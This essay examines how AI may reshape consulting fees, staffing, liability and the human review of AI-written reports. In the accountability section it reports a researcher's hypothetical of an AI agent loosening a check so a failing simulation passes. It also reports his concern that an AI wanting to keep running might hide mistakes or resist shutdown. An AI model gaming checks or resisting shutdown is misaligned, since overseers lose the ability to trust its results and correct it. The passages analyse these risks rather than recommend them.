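4. Whatever clients still want, such as an endorsement or someone to blame, takes far fewer people to supply, or was worth paying for only because it came with the analysis.

Any of these steps could fail on its own. A manufacturer might have excellent AI analysis and still pay a consultancy the old fee, because its lenders want the consultancy's name on the report.

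### Are AI models any good at strategy?

In March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina described a tendency of AI models to recommend fashionable strategies with little regard for the client's situation, which they called "trendslop". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each time, the model had to choose between two answers to a business dilemma, such as whether to automate jobs or use technology to help the people doing them, or whether to put short-term or long-term growth first.

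All seven models usually clustered around the same strategy, though their choices should have varied if they had depended on the details of each case. The preference often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study. The researchers attribute the bias to the models' training text, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

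If a model would have made the same recommendation whatever the company's situation, the recommendation gives the client almost no information, even if the report seems to fit the company closely. It is no more informative than a favourable report picked from ten runs of the model.

But a model that always recommends long-term growth will usually be right if most companies really do neglect the long term. A board deciding whether to hire consultants would also want to know how consultants answer the same questions. The researchers themselves compare the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", and consultancies have a long record of spreading fashions. Decades before companies could consult a chatbot, DiMaggio and Powell thought McKinsey's advice was making organisations more alike. Rogelberg also cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that consultants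 often create only an "impression of value". If they are right, AI doesn't have to be very good to replace consultants.

It is unclear whether the newest models have the same bias. Developers have released several stronger generations since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. These can work through a company's accounts, so they should rely less on slogans. However, they are trained on much of the same text, so the bias could persist even as their arithmetic improves. A good retest would use pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the factory's costs are 20 percent above or below its rivals', and check whether the model changes its recommendation, as it should if it is weighing the evidence.

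*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper accepted for a special journal issue on whether AI can do strategy, is more pessimistic, arguing that the architecture of language models prevents them from making novel scientific and strategic breakthroughs. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so the claim about science looks wrong. Strategy could still be harder, because a computer can check a proof but nobody can check a strategy before trying it. Most clients don't need a breakthrough, though. For example, a board that wants to know how much a closure would save needs competent analysis of cost data.

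AI is therefore already good enough to replace much of what junior consultants produce. It is less able to carry out a whole project. Epoch AI found that even the best models' work on complete tasks needed correction.

### Can clients do without the adviser?

Some large clients can do the analysis themselves. JPMorgan replaced its proxy advisers' research with its own AI system, and English hospitals that employed more internal planners spent less on consultants even before AI. But a manufacturer with one overworked finance director may have nobody to assemble the data or notice that the clean-up costs are missing from the model's analysis. It also can't get its competitors' costs from a model that has no data on them, whereas a consultancy that has worked for several companies in the industry knows roughly what is normal.

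A client can benefit from being able to do its own analysis even if it still hires a consultancy. Suppose the manufacturer could produce the factory study for 40,000 dollars of AI and checking, plus 60,000 dollars of its managers' time. It then has little reason to pay a consultancy much more than 100,000 dollars for the analysis alone, and can use that figure to negotiate. Clients have started to do this. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reported in August that companies were demanding savings from the Big Four and from Accenture, a large technology services firm.

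AI has also given consultants new work, because many companies need help installing and using it. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic’s new AI venture* that the AI developer Anthropic is now moving into advisory work. Anthropic would have less reason to offer advice if clients could get everything they needed from a subscription. It could take some of this work from the consultancies, but it would be an awkward source of outside validation for a decision to buy its own product.

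### How a firm earns money on junior staff

A consulting firm is usually a pyramid, with a few partners who own the business at the top, salaried managers below them, and a larger number of junior staff at the bottom. The firm charges clients more for an hour of a junior's time than that hour costs, and the partners share the difference as profit.

Suppose the consultancy bills its $1,000,000 factory report by the hour, as follows. The figures are again invented, and the partner gets a share of the profit instead of a salary.

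| | Hours | Rate charged | Cost per hour | Total charged | Total cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Managers | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Juniors | 2,200 | 250 | 125 | 550,000 | 275,000 | 275,000 |
| Total | 2,900 | | | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |

Two-thirds of the profit comes from other people's hours, and nearly half comes from the juniors alone.

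In the earlier breakdown of this fee, analysis accounted for 400,000 dollars, and the endorsement, the blame absorption and the rest accounted for 600,000. The invoice doesn't list those other components. The firm charges for them mostly through the markup on its staff's time, so it loses money on them when the staff have less to do.

If AI removes 90 percent of the managers' and juniors' hours, the effect on profit depends on how the firm charges.

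| | Client pays | Staff cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| After AI, same hourly rates | 280,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 |
| After AI, fixed price, several acceptable firms | 640,000 | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| After AI, fixed price, one acceptable firm | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 960,000 |

At the old hourly rates, the client saves 720,000 dollars, although the analysis has become only 360,000 dollars cheaper. The client therefore gets everything else for less than half of what it used to pay. To restore its profit under hourly billing, the firm would have to charge 2,800 dollars an hour for the partner's time. Many clients would refuse that rate but might accept a fixed price for the same total.

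Firms therefore have a strong reason to stop billing by the hour, and some are doing so. Ted Levine, a senior executive at the technology services firm Capgemini, discusses the shift in an interview, *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold* (Lorica, 2026). So even if consultants' fees have depended on hours until now, they need not fall in proportion to hours in future. Clients will want a share of the saving, and the size of that share depends mostly on how many other firms they would accept.

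Cheap analysis affects junior staff first because they do the work that AI does best, such as collecting data, building spreadsheets and drafting slides. They are also the easiest group to shrink, because many leave every year and a firm can hire fewer graduates instead of dismissing anyone.

PwC's American chief executive, Paul Griggs, said in summer 2026 that the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). But firms also cut graduate recruitment in ordinary slumps, because it is the least painful way to save money, so this change isn't strong evidence of AI's effect. The head of PwC's British firm expects the hiring of young people in professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). He has an interest in attracting applicants, so his forecast isn't strong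 evidence either.

### Revenue, staff and partners' profits

The best-known strategy firms, McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain, disclose little about their finances. They have no public shareholders, so they have no share price and don't have to publish full accounts. Rogelberg reports that McKinsey cut hundreds of jobs around November 2025, but that is a small share of its tens of thousands of employees.

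In the year to July 2026, revenue at EY's British strategy arm, EY-Parthenon, grew by 6 percent, while revenue from EY's other British consulting work fell by 3 percent, according to Ward-Brennan (2026), in *EY partner pay jumps to £870k despite consulting slump*. We would expect this difference if strategy clients were paying largely for a respected name and other clients largely for labour. However, EY-Parthenon also advises on mergers, so a busier market for deals might explain its growth. The figures also cover only one firm, in one country and one year.

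The Big Four publish more, although their totals combine consulting with audit and tax. Partners' profits have risen even where revenue has not.

| British firm | Financial year to | Change in revenue | Change in average profit per partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PwC, including the Middle East | June 2026 | down 3 percent | up 8 percent, to 935,000 pounds |
| EY | July 2026 | up 2 percent | up 11 percent, to 870,000 pounds |
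| Deloitte | May 2025 | down 1 percent | up 4 percent, to 1,051,000 pounds |
| KPMG, including Switzerland | September 2025 | up 20 percent after a merger | up 11 percent, to 880,000 pounds |

The older figures come from Deloitte UK and from City AM's *KPMG posts strong revenue growth in first UK-Swiss results*. KPMG's revenue jumped because it combined its British and Swiss businesses, and the firm credited "careful cost management" for its profits. *Deloitte hikes pay for top boss while headcount shrinks* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that Deloitte has since reduced its headcount, partly through targeted job cuts, while raising one chief executive's pay by almost half.

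PwC cut its staff much faster than its revenue fell. Average headcount dropped 12 percent, from about 35,430 to 31,206, according to Business Quarter's *PwC group revenue falls three per cent* (2026). Total revenue fell 3 percent, from 6.35 billion pounds (PwC UK, 2025) to 6.16 billion in 2026, while consulting revenue fell by around 10 percent. Total revenue per employee therefore rose 10 percent, from about 179,000 pounds to 197,000.

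If fees were falling in line with hours, revenue per employee should have stayed roughly the same. But revenue per employee is a crude measure of what clients pay for an hour's work. A firm can raise it without AI by dismissing underused staff or charging more for audits. To test the argument properly, we would need the prices and hours of comparable consulting projects, which the accounts don't give.

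### Technology firms and their share prices

Accenture and Capgemini also call themselves consultancies, but much of their work is building and running clients' computer systems. Companies rarely hire them to make an unpopular decision acceptable. If AI were already reducing demand for skilled work whose value depends little on legitimacy, we might expect to see it in these firms' revenue.

Accenture has kept growing so far. Its revenue was 69.67 billion dollars in the year to August 2025 (AP, *Accenture*, 2025). In the quarter to May 2026, revenue was 5.6 percent higher than a year earlier, though new orders were weaker than analysts had expected (Jain and Khandelwal, *Accenture postQ*, 2026). The shortfall was mainly in managed services, where Accenture runs part of a client's operations. Growth rose to 6.2 percent in the next quarter, and the company forecast 3 to 6 percent for the following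 year (24/7 Wall St., *Accenture Q4 FY2026*, 2026). Accenture reported growth in every region and type of work.

Investors were much gloomier. Accenture lost more than 57 percent of its market value in the year to June 2026, and Capgemini lost nearly 40 percent (Holloway, 2026, *Consulting Firms Face AI Threat as Shares Slide Up to 57%*). Accenture's shares rose 15.8 percent on 1 October, when it published its results (Insider Monkey, *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*), but a share that has lost 57 percent of its value has to rise 133 percent to recover.

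Accenture's revenue can rise while its share price falls because this year's revenue comes partly from contracts signed earlier, whereas the share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. Investors may think that AI will eventually do the work Accenture's staff do now, and that the current demand for help with installing AI is temporary. They could be wrong, and their opinion of technology services is weak evidence of what a board will pay McKinsey to endorse a factory closure.

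Capgemini is hiring as if it expects to need people. Levine told Lorica that the firm had increased its American university recruitment tenfold while other companies were pulling back. A tenfold increase would mean only a few hundred jobs if Capgemini had previously hired a few dozen graduates a year.

### Other reasons for the slump

Consulting was slowing down before AI could do much of the work. Clients bought a lot of advice during the pandemic, and firms hired heavily to supply it. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream*, calls this a "sugar rush" that ended amid the AI craze and a stagnant economy. Employees then had few other jobs to go to, so few left and the firms had too many people. This overstaffing alone could explain many of the layoffs, possibly including KPMG's plan to cut 200 jobs from its advisory business.

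The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. PwC's worldwide growth fell from 9.9 percent to 3.7 percent in the year to June 2024, when AI models were far weaker than they are now, and then to 2.9 percent a year later, according to *PwC's growth stutters as it cuts head count*. In the year to June 2026, as the models improved rapidly, revenue grew 3.5 percent in local currency to a record 60.2 billion dollars (Bramwell 2026, *PwC Global Revenue Exceeds $60 Billion in FY 2026*). If AI were already destroying much of the demand, we would expect growth to have slowed further that year.

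Politics and war in the Middle East explain much of the trouble at PwC's British firm. The Irish Times' *PwC UK revenues slide for first time in more than a decade* (2026) reports the firm's first fall in revenue in over ten years, but the accounts include its Middle Eastern business. Revenue in Britain rose by around 2 percent, or roughly 90 million pounds, while revenue elsewhere in the group fell by about 280 million. The Irish Times' *PwC revenue growth trails Deloitte and EY* (2026) attributes the weakness in the Middle East to the war in Iran and a slowdown in work for the Saudi government. The Irish Times' *PwC UK cuts jobs as revenue growth slows sharply* (2025) reports that PwC's Middle Eastern revenue grew by 26 percent in the year to June 2024 and by only 0.4 percent the year after.

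The American government also cut its spending on consultants in 2025. Federal work had made up 8 percent of Accenture's revenue in 2024, but delays and cancellations reduced its growth by only about 0.2 percentage points, according to The Star's *Accenture beats revenue estimates, plans $865 million restructuring amid AI shift* (2025). A consultancy that depended on federal agencies would have suffered far more than a firm as large and varied as Accenture.

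AI may still have contributed to the slump. EY's consulting revenue fell in Britain, where the Saudi government's budget matters much less, and firms that expect AI to do more of the work may be slow to replace the people they cut. A recovery in demand would help separate the causes. The slump was mostly an ordinary one if firms go back to hiring graduates at the old rate, but AI becomes a much better explanation if revenue recovers and graduate hiring does not.

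### What if clients were always buying the name?

Someone can accept that AI does the analysis well and still expect consulting to prosper. If clients were always paying mainly for legitimacy, AI has only made one input cheaper, which gives them no reason to leave. In the factory example, a consultancy whose name the lenders trust most keeps its whole fee and makes more profit because the analysis costs less.

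Partners' rising profits and EY-Parthenon's growth fit this account, but partners' profits also rise after ordinary job cuts, at least for a while. The account also depends on weak competition, because otherwise rival firms would pass the saving on to clients. If competition also cut into the firm's profits, its endorsement would become less credible.

The analysis may also have helped make the consultancy's name persuasive. A plant manager might accept a closure partly because eight consultants spent two months at the factory and talked to everyone there. If she learns that the firm had an AI system read the files over a weekend instead, its name may persuade her less, even if the conclusion is the same. The firm could keep the work she sees, such as the visits and interviews, and leave the spreadsheets to AI, but that would probably preserve only a minority of the hours.

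Even a consultancy that keeps its whole fee needs far fewer people. After the 90 percent cut, the factory report takes 470 hours instead of 2,900. To keep all its managers and juniors busy, the firm would have to sell ten times as many reports.

Lower prices would bring in some new clients, but probably not ones who need legitimacy. The median Belgian company that hired strategy consultants had about 90 employees, and most companies are much smaller. The owner of a company with ten employees has few people to persuade. She mainly wants advice on what to do, which she can get from an AI system without a consultancy's name on it.

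Consultants could also do more work that is neither analysis nor endorsement. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong argues in *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?* (2026) that getting a company to carry out recommended changes is a "contact sport" that only humans can play. For example, someone has to sit down with the manager who keeps postponing the new production schedule and find out why. If clients will pay for this work, firms could move their staff into it. But it is a different business, in which a graduate with six weeks' experience of the industry has less to offer than someone who has run a factory.

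The argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about jobs than about fees. AI is likely to reduce the number of people who work on each report, whether clients are buying analysis or legitimacy, but it is still unclear whether it will also reduce what clients pay.

### Watching fees and hours

The most useful evidence would be how far fees fall compared with hours. In the factory example, total hours drop by 84 percent. The fee falls by 72 percent if the firm keeps its hourly rates, by 36 percent if several firms compete at a fixed price, and not at all if lenders trust only one firm. If actual fees fall almost as fast as hours, clients were mostly paying for the labour or can now get everything else very cheaply. If fees fall much less, clients value something besides the analysis or have nowhere else to go.

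Other observations would help to tell these possibilities apart.

| What to observe | If clients mostly wanted analysis | If clients mostly wanted legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees at famous and obscure firms | Fall at both | Fall mainly at obscure firms |
| Projects that nobody opposes, compared with closures and mergers | Spending falls on both | Spending falls mainly on the unopposed projects |
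| A client brings its own AI analysis and asks a consultancy to endorse it | Clients rarely pay for this | Clients pay nearly the old fee |
| Partner profit on each project | Falls | Holds steady or rises |

The most revealing evidence would be how much clients will pay for an endorsement without the analysis, because it would show whether the two can be sold separately. A consultancy may refuse to endorse work it hasn't done, but it could offer to review the client's model and question the client's managers. If boards paid 600,000 dollars for a two-week review, it would be hard to defend the claim that an endorsement has value only as part of a full study.

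Private firms rarely disclose the price and hours of a project. The 14 percent discount that KPMG International won on its own audit became public only because people talked to a newspaper. Public contracts are a better source because some list hourly rates and a maximum price, as West Virginia University's did. Researchers could compare contracts for similar work from 2022 and 2027. They would need timesheets as well as invoices, because a firm that still bills by the hour has a reason not to tell its client how many hours AI has saved.

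## The argument that accountability keeps humans employed

A client that no longer needs a consultancy's analysts may still want the consultancy to answer for the result. People who expect accountability to protect professional jobs rely on four claims:

1. Somebody has to answer for decisions that matter.
2. An AI system can't, because it has no assets, career or legal standing.
3. Clients don't want to answer alone, so they will pay an outsider to answer with them.
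4. Nobody can answer for work without checking it, and checking takes many people.

Regulators defend the first two most firmly, as Britain's FRC does for audits and the SEC's Brian Daly does for shareholder votes. Professionals tend to agree. In July 2026, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls brought together 22 software practitioners and academics, who broadly agreed that accountability for a system's design has to stay with people (*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, 2026).

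People who make their living from a task aren't neutral judges of whether a machine can take it over. The participants also gave little support to the claim that checking AI's work takes many people. They checked its proposals closely only when a mistake could do serious harm, and one was content to accept things "that I don't fully understand" if the possible damage was limited. Others relied on automated tests or had one AI model criticise another's work.

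### A company can answer for a machine

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, carefully defends the claim that an AI system can't answer for anything. His example is an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening the check that would have revealed a problem. A scientist who did that would knowingly risk her career. The agent may predict the consequences well, and engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, but it has nothing of its own to lose when it chooses.

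DeBardeleben considers giving AI systems something to lose. A system that wanted to keep running might respond to threats, but it might also hide its mistakes or resist being shut down, so he prefers to build safeguards around the system instead.

He also considers the objection that nobody expects an autopilot to answer for a crash, because we hold the people and companies behind it responsible. He thinks this is partly right. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it affects the AI system's behavior only through choices the company made earlier, such as what the system may do without permission.

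That limitation matters less for advice than for the computer systems DeBardeleben has in mind. An agent with the right password can change a simulation in a second. A board usually takes weeks to act on a report about closing a factory, so a person has time to read the report and refuse to sign it.

Companies are already responsible for the information their machines give people. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot's incorrect advice to a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

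An AI system has no assets or legal standing, so a company has to take responsibility for its work, but this doesn't mean that people have to do the work. The company could be a consultancy, an AI vendor, an insurer or the client itself. Much depends on how much each is willing to pay when something goes wrong.

### What vendors, consultancies and insurers will pay for

AI vendors accept very little responsibility for the advice their products give. In their 2025 standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised, with some exceptions, to defend customers against claims that the service or its output infringed copyright. They did not promise that the output would be correct, and they generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

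Consultancies limit their liability too. A contract often caps it at the fee for the project or a small multiple of the fee, and may rule out claims for lost profits. Australian law also allows members of approved professional schemes to limit their liability. Deloitte (2025) noted this at the foot of a letter to the finance department explaining errors in one of its reports.

Suppose the report on the manufacturer's factory leaves out a clean-up bill, and the company loses $10 million as a result. Suppose also that the company can prove that whoever supplied the report was careless.

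| Supplier of the report | Limit on liability | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy, capped at its fee | 1,000,000 | 10 percent |
| Consultancy, capped at three times its fee | 3,000,000 | 30 percent |
| AI vendor, capped at a year's subscription | 24,000 | 0.24 percent |

The consultancy is the better one to sue, but the company bears most of the loss in every case. A company would be unlikely to pay a consultancy's whole fee mainly for the chance of recovering it.

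A vendor or an insurer could also match the consultancy's promise for a price. If there is a 2 percent chance of a successful claim for $1,000,000, the expected cost is $20,000. An insurer that charged $30,000 would make a profit, and the manufacturer would pay less than the $50,000 for liability cover in the earlier breakdown of the consultancy's fee. But the insurer would need a good estimate of how often the AI system makes expensive mistakes, and would probably insist on some checks.

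Insurers disagree about whether to take such risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These policies don't normally cover bad professional advice. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley matters more to advisers, because it was designed for professional and directors' liability policies and applies to almost any use of AI. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the company Armilla began to offer cover, through underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected.

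That kind of cover suits a customer service chatbot, which answers similar questions thousands of times, so an insurer can measure its error rate. An insurer can't do that for a board's decision to close a particular factory, which happens only once. If exclusions like Berkley's became common, a consultancy would also have trouble insuring reports it wrote with AI. It might then keep more people on the analysis than any sign-off rule would require.

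In the European Union, vendors will soon be liable for some kinds of harm regardless of their contract terms. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and a court can presume that the system was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

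But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use purely for business. A company that loses $10 million by following bad AI advice gets nothing, because it isn't an individual and its loss is purely financial. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove that careless use or development of AI had caused harm. Vendors in Europe will therefore be liable for injuries long before they are liable for poor business advice.

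### What happened when Deloitte had to answer

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The department wanted an independent firm to state whether the system worked as the law and government policy required. Deloitte's July 2025 report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, in Fortune).

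An academic who studies welfare, not the client, noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, whose enquiry appears in emails published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. On 2 September Deloitte said that its staff had used AI near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if the staff had reviewed the output only briefly.

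Deloitte refunded 97,587 dollars, according to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites the finance department. The refund was about 22 percent of the contract. The partner in charge was leaving by December, and the department's head believed Deloitte had disciplined some staff, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The finance department asked every federal agency that had used Deloitte in the past year whether it had similar concerns. It also reviewed Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

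The department kept the report despite its invented references, and told CFO Dive that the corrected version retained the substance of the review. Even the Greens, who wanted a full refund from Deloitte, cited the report's findings as evidence against the welfare system.

The scandal had no visible effect on Deloitte's total revenue. Deloitte Australia (2026) reported revenue of 2.55 billion dollars for the year to May 2026, the year the story broke. Deloitte Australia (2025) had reported the same rounded figure a year earlier. The firm called its latest result an "8.5% turnaround" from an 8.3 percent fall, which means revenue grew by about 0.2 percent. The refund equalled about 20 minutes of revenue, averaged over every hour of the year. The accounts can't show whether revenue would have grown faster without the scandal.

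Its government work is harder to judge. According to a Reuters analysis in Malay Mail (2026), new federal contracts with the Big Four fell from 637 million dollars in 2024 to 348 million in 2025. But most of 2025 had passed before the errors became widely known, and the figures cover all four firms. The value of their federal contracts had also been falling for years, by 51 percent since 2021–22 according to the Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026).

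The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) records no breaches of the government's supplier code in three reports on large consultancy contracts. Those reports cover only contracts worth at least 2 million dollars, so the welfare review was too small to appear. They do include a 9.1 million dollar contract, still active in the second half of 2025, under which Deloitte advised the finance department itself on property.

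Two of Deloitte's rivals suffered much more for a different kind of misconduct, according to the Reuters analysis.

| Firm in Australia | What went wrong | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Errors from AI in a government report | Partial refund, apology, partner left |
| PwC, 2023 | Shared confidential tax policy details to win clients | No new government contracts for over a year; sold its government advisory business for 1 dollar; revenue fell 26 percent |
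| KPMG, 2026 | Allegedly shared clients' confidential information to win audits | Chief executive and top auditor quit; no bids for new federal work until 30 September |

The government punished PwC far more severely for betraying its trust than it punished Deloitte for careless work. If other clients do the same, advisers have a stronger reason to keep secrets than to check references.

Checking the references would have been cheap. If the report had 200 references and each took five minutes to look up, the work would have taken about 17 hours and cost roughly 5,000 dollars at 300 dollars an hour. The refund alone was about 20 times that, so the check was worth the cost if Deloitte saw even a 5 percent chance of getting caught. Whoever prepared the references may have been thinking about a deadline rather than the firm's finances.

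*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same problem in a study of university mergers, for which Western Australia paid 166,000 dollars. In October 2026 critics found made-up references in the study, starting with a post on Reddit, and Deloitte called them minor errors. Guardian Australia then found that the study gave the total of two costs as 399 million dollars when they add up to 659 million, though it isn't clear whether AI caused that mistake. The state is asking for its money back. The study seems to date from 2025, so it doesn't show that Deloitte failed to learn from the welfare report.

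### Do clients escape having to answer?

The Australian department hired Deloitte but still ended up answering for the firm's report. The department's head, Natalie James, had to explain the report to senators, and said it had made news around the world for reasons she would have preferred to avoid. Deloitte took much of the criticism, but the department would have had no invented references to explain if it had not hired the firm.

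After journalists investigated a 1.6 million dollar report that Deloitte had prepared with AI for a Canadian provincial government, the firm helped the government write its response, according to *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026). The watchdog concluded that it couldn't investigate. An adviser that shares the client's embarrassment has good reason to help play down the problem, which may please the client but makes the adviser less accountable to everyone else.

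Clients still have reasons to share responsibility with other people. Some mock jurors' answers suggested that a chief executive who relies on AI alone risks taking any blame that people can't assign to the machine. JPMorgan, on the other hand, had the staff to defend its votes and was happy to cast them in its own name. The clients who most want to share responsibility are probably those with less expertise, or with a decision that people will fight.

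### When does review become a signature?

A person really reviews work only if she has the time, knowledge and documents to find a serious mistake, and the power to send the work back. Otherwise she is just signing it. Clients can easily miss the difference because they receive a signed report either way.

Suppose a firm's AI system produces 300 short reports a day, each of which used to take an employee four hours. One reviewer working an eight-hour day can spend 1.6 minutes on each report. If 5 percent of the reports contain a serious error, there are 15 such reports a day. The table shows what happens if the firm gives each report more time. The error and detection rates are invented.

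| Minutes per report | Reviewers needed | Share of errors caught | Errors that pass each day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 1 | 20 percent | 12 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 60 percent | 6 |
| 60 | 37.5 | 90 percent | 1.5 |
| 240 | 150 | 95 percent | 0.75 |

A single reviewer could sign every report, but she could not seriously be said to be checking them. She lets through 12 errors a day, or 3,000 in a working year of 250 days. If reviewers spend an hour on each report, they catch most of the errors, and the firm still needs only a quarter of its original 150 employees. It keeps all 150 only if reviewing a report takes as long as writing one.

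Experiments suggest that the lower detection rates are plausible, even for experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

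Consultants can also miss AI's mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave several hundred Boston Consulting Group employees a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used it. Newer models would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but the remaining ones may not be easier to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct reports in a row has less reason to look hard at the next one.

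One remedy is for the reviewer to reach her own conclusion before she sees the AI system's. That protects her from its influence, but she then has to do most of the original work, so the firm saves little. *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises the possibility that rigorous monitoring of AI in high-stakes work could cost so much that it would be cheaper to give the work to people. It also uses "span of control", an idea from management research, to ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee before tiredness causes too many errors. The number depends on the work, and nobody has a general figure.

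A cheaper remedy is to have another AI system choose what the reviewer sees. Suppose it flags 30 of the 300 reports, and these contain 12 of the day's 15 errors. The reviewer has 16 minutes for each flagged report. If she catches half of the errors in them, 9 of the 15 errors get through instead of 12, and the firm still employs only one reviewer. DeBardeleben wants the process that proposes an action to be separate from the one that approves it, but a second AI system could do at least some of the approving if it were different enough from the first not to make the same mistakes.

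Regulators can also loosen a sign-off rule in stages, as Utah is doing with prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has allowed Nolla Health's AI system to write first prescriptions for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

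In another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, doctors must agree with the AI system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 before they review only monthly samples, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. High agreement is reassuring only if the doctors are paying attention, since a doctor who approved everything without reading it would agree every time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. Doctors remain involved throughout, but they spend less and less time on each prescription.

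### New demand for checking AI's work

AI might create more checking work than it removes. Companies that use AI to screen job applicants or approve loans may want an outsider to confirm that the system works, and readers of AI-written reports may want someone to verify them. Accountants are well placed to sell this assurance because they are already known for checking things and have rules about independence.

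The market for AI assurance is growing from a small base. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government estimated that 524 firms in Britain were selling AI assurance, employing about 12,600 people and contributing around 1 billion pounds a year to the economy. That workforce is about two-fifths the size of PwC's British group. The government said the industry's annual contribution could pass 6.5 billion pounds by 2035 if obstacles to growth were removed, but this forecast may be generous because the government wants to promote the industry.

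Much of this work involves testing software, which needs different skills from auditing accounts or advising boards. It can also be automated, like the work it checks. An AI system can look up 200 references in minutes, and clients may prefer that to paying a second firm. Outsiders also do some checking for free. An academic caught the errors in the Australian welfare report, and a Reddit user started the search that exposed the report on universities.

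Demand for human assurance should be strongest where mistakes are expensive and hard for machines to detect. If a report leaves out a clean-up bill because nobody gave the AI system the engineers' memo, a second AI system with the same documents will probably miss it too, so somebody has to ask the engineers what else they know.

### Accountable firms with fewer people

Accountable firms can keep a role even if AI does nearly all the analysis, as long as somebody must answer for important decisions, an AI system can't take that responsibility alone, and some clients don't want to take it by themselves. The evidence supports each of these conditions, at least for contested decisions and for work that the law requires a firm to sign, such as audits. Deloitte explained itself, apologised and repaid some money, which no AI system could have done. But the firm didn't need many people for this,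 and an AI vendor willing to accept similar obligations could compete for the role.

Keeping today's number of jobs depends on the remaining claim, that checking takes many people. In the example of 300 reports a day, the firm would have to sell 12 times as many reports to keep all 150 employees busy with 20-minute reviews, or four times as many with hour-long reviews. Even if lower prices brought in that much business, few clients would pay for an hour of checking on a small decision.

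How long the firm spends on each review depends on what its mistakes cost it. Moving from 20 minutes to an hour takes 25 more reviewers and stops 4.5 more errors a day. If a reviewer costs 800 dollars a day, the extra reviewers cost 20,000 dollars a day, or about 4,400 dollars for each additional error stopped. The firm will hire them only if the average missed error costs it more than that, counting the many that nobody ever notices. Low liability caps and small refunds make the firm less likely to hire them. Clients who want people to check the work properly may have to punish carelessness about as severely as Australia punished PwC's breach of confidence.
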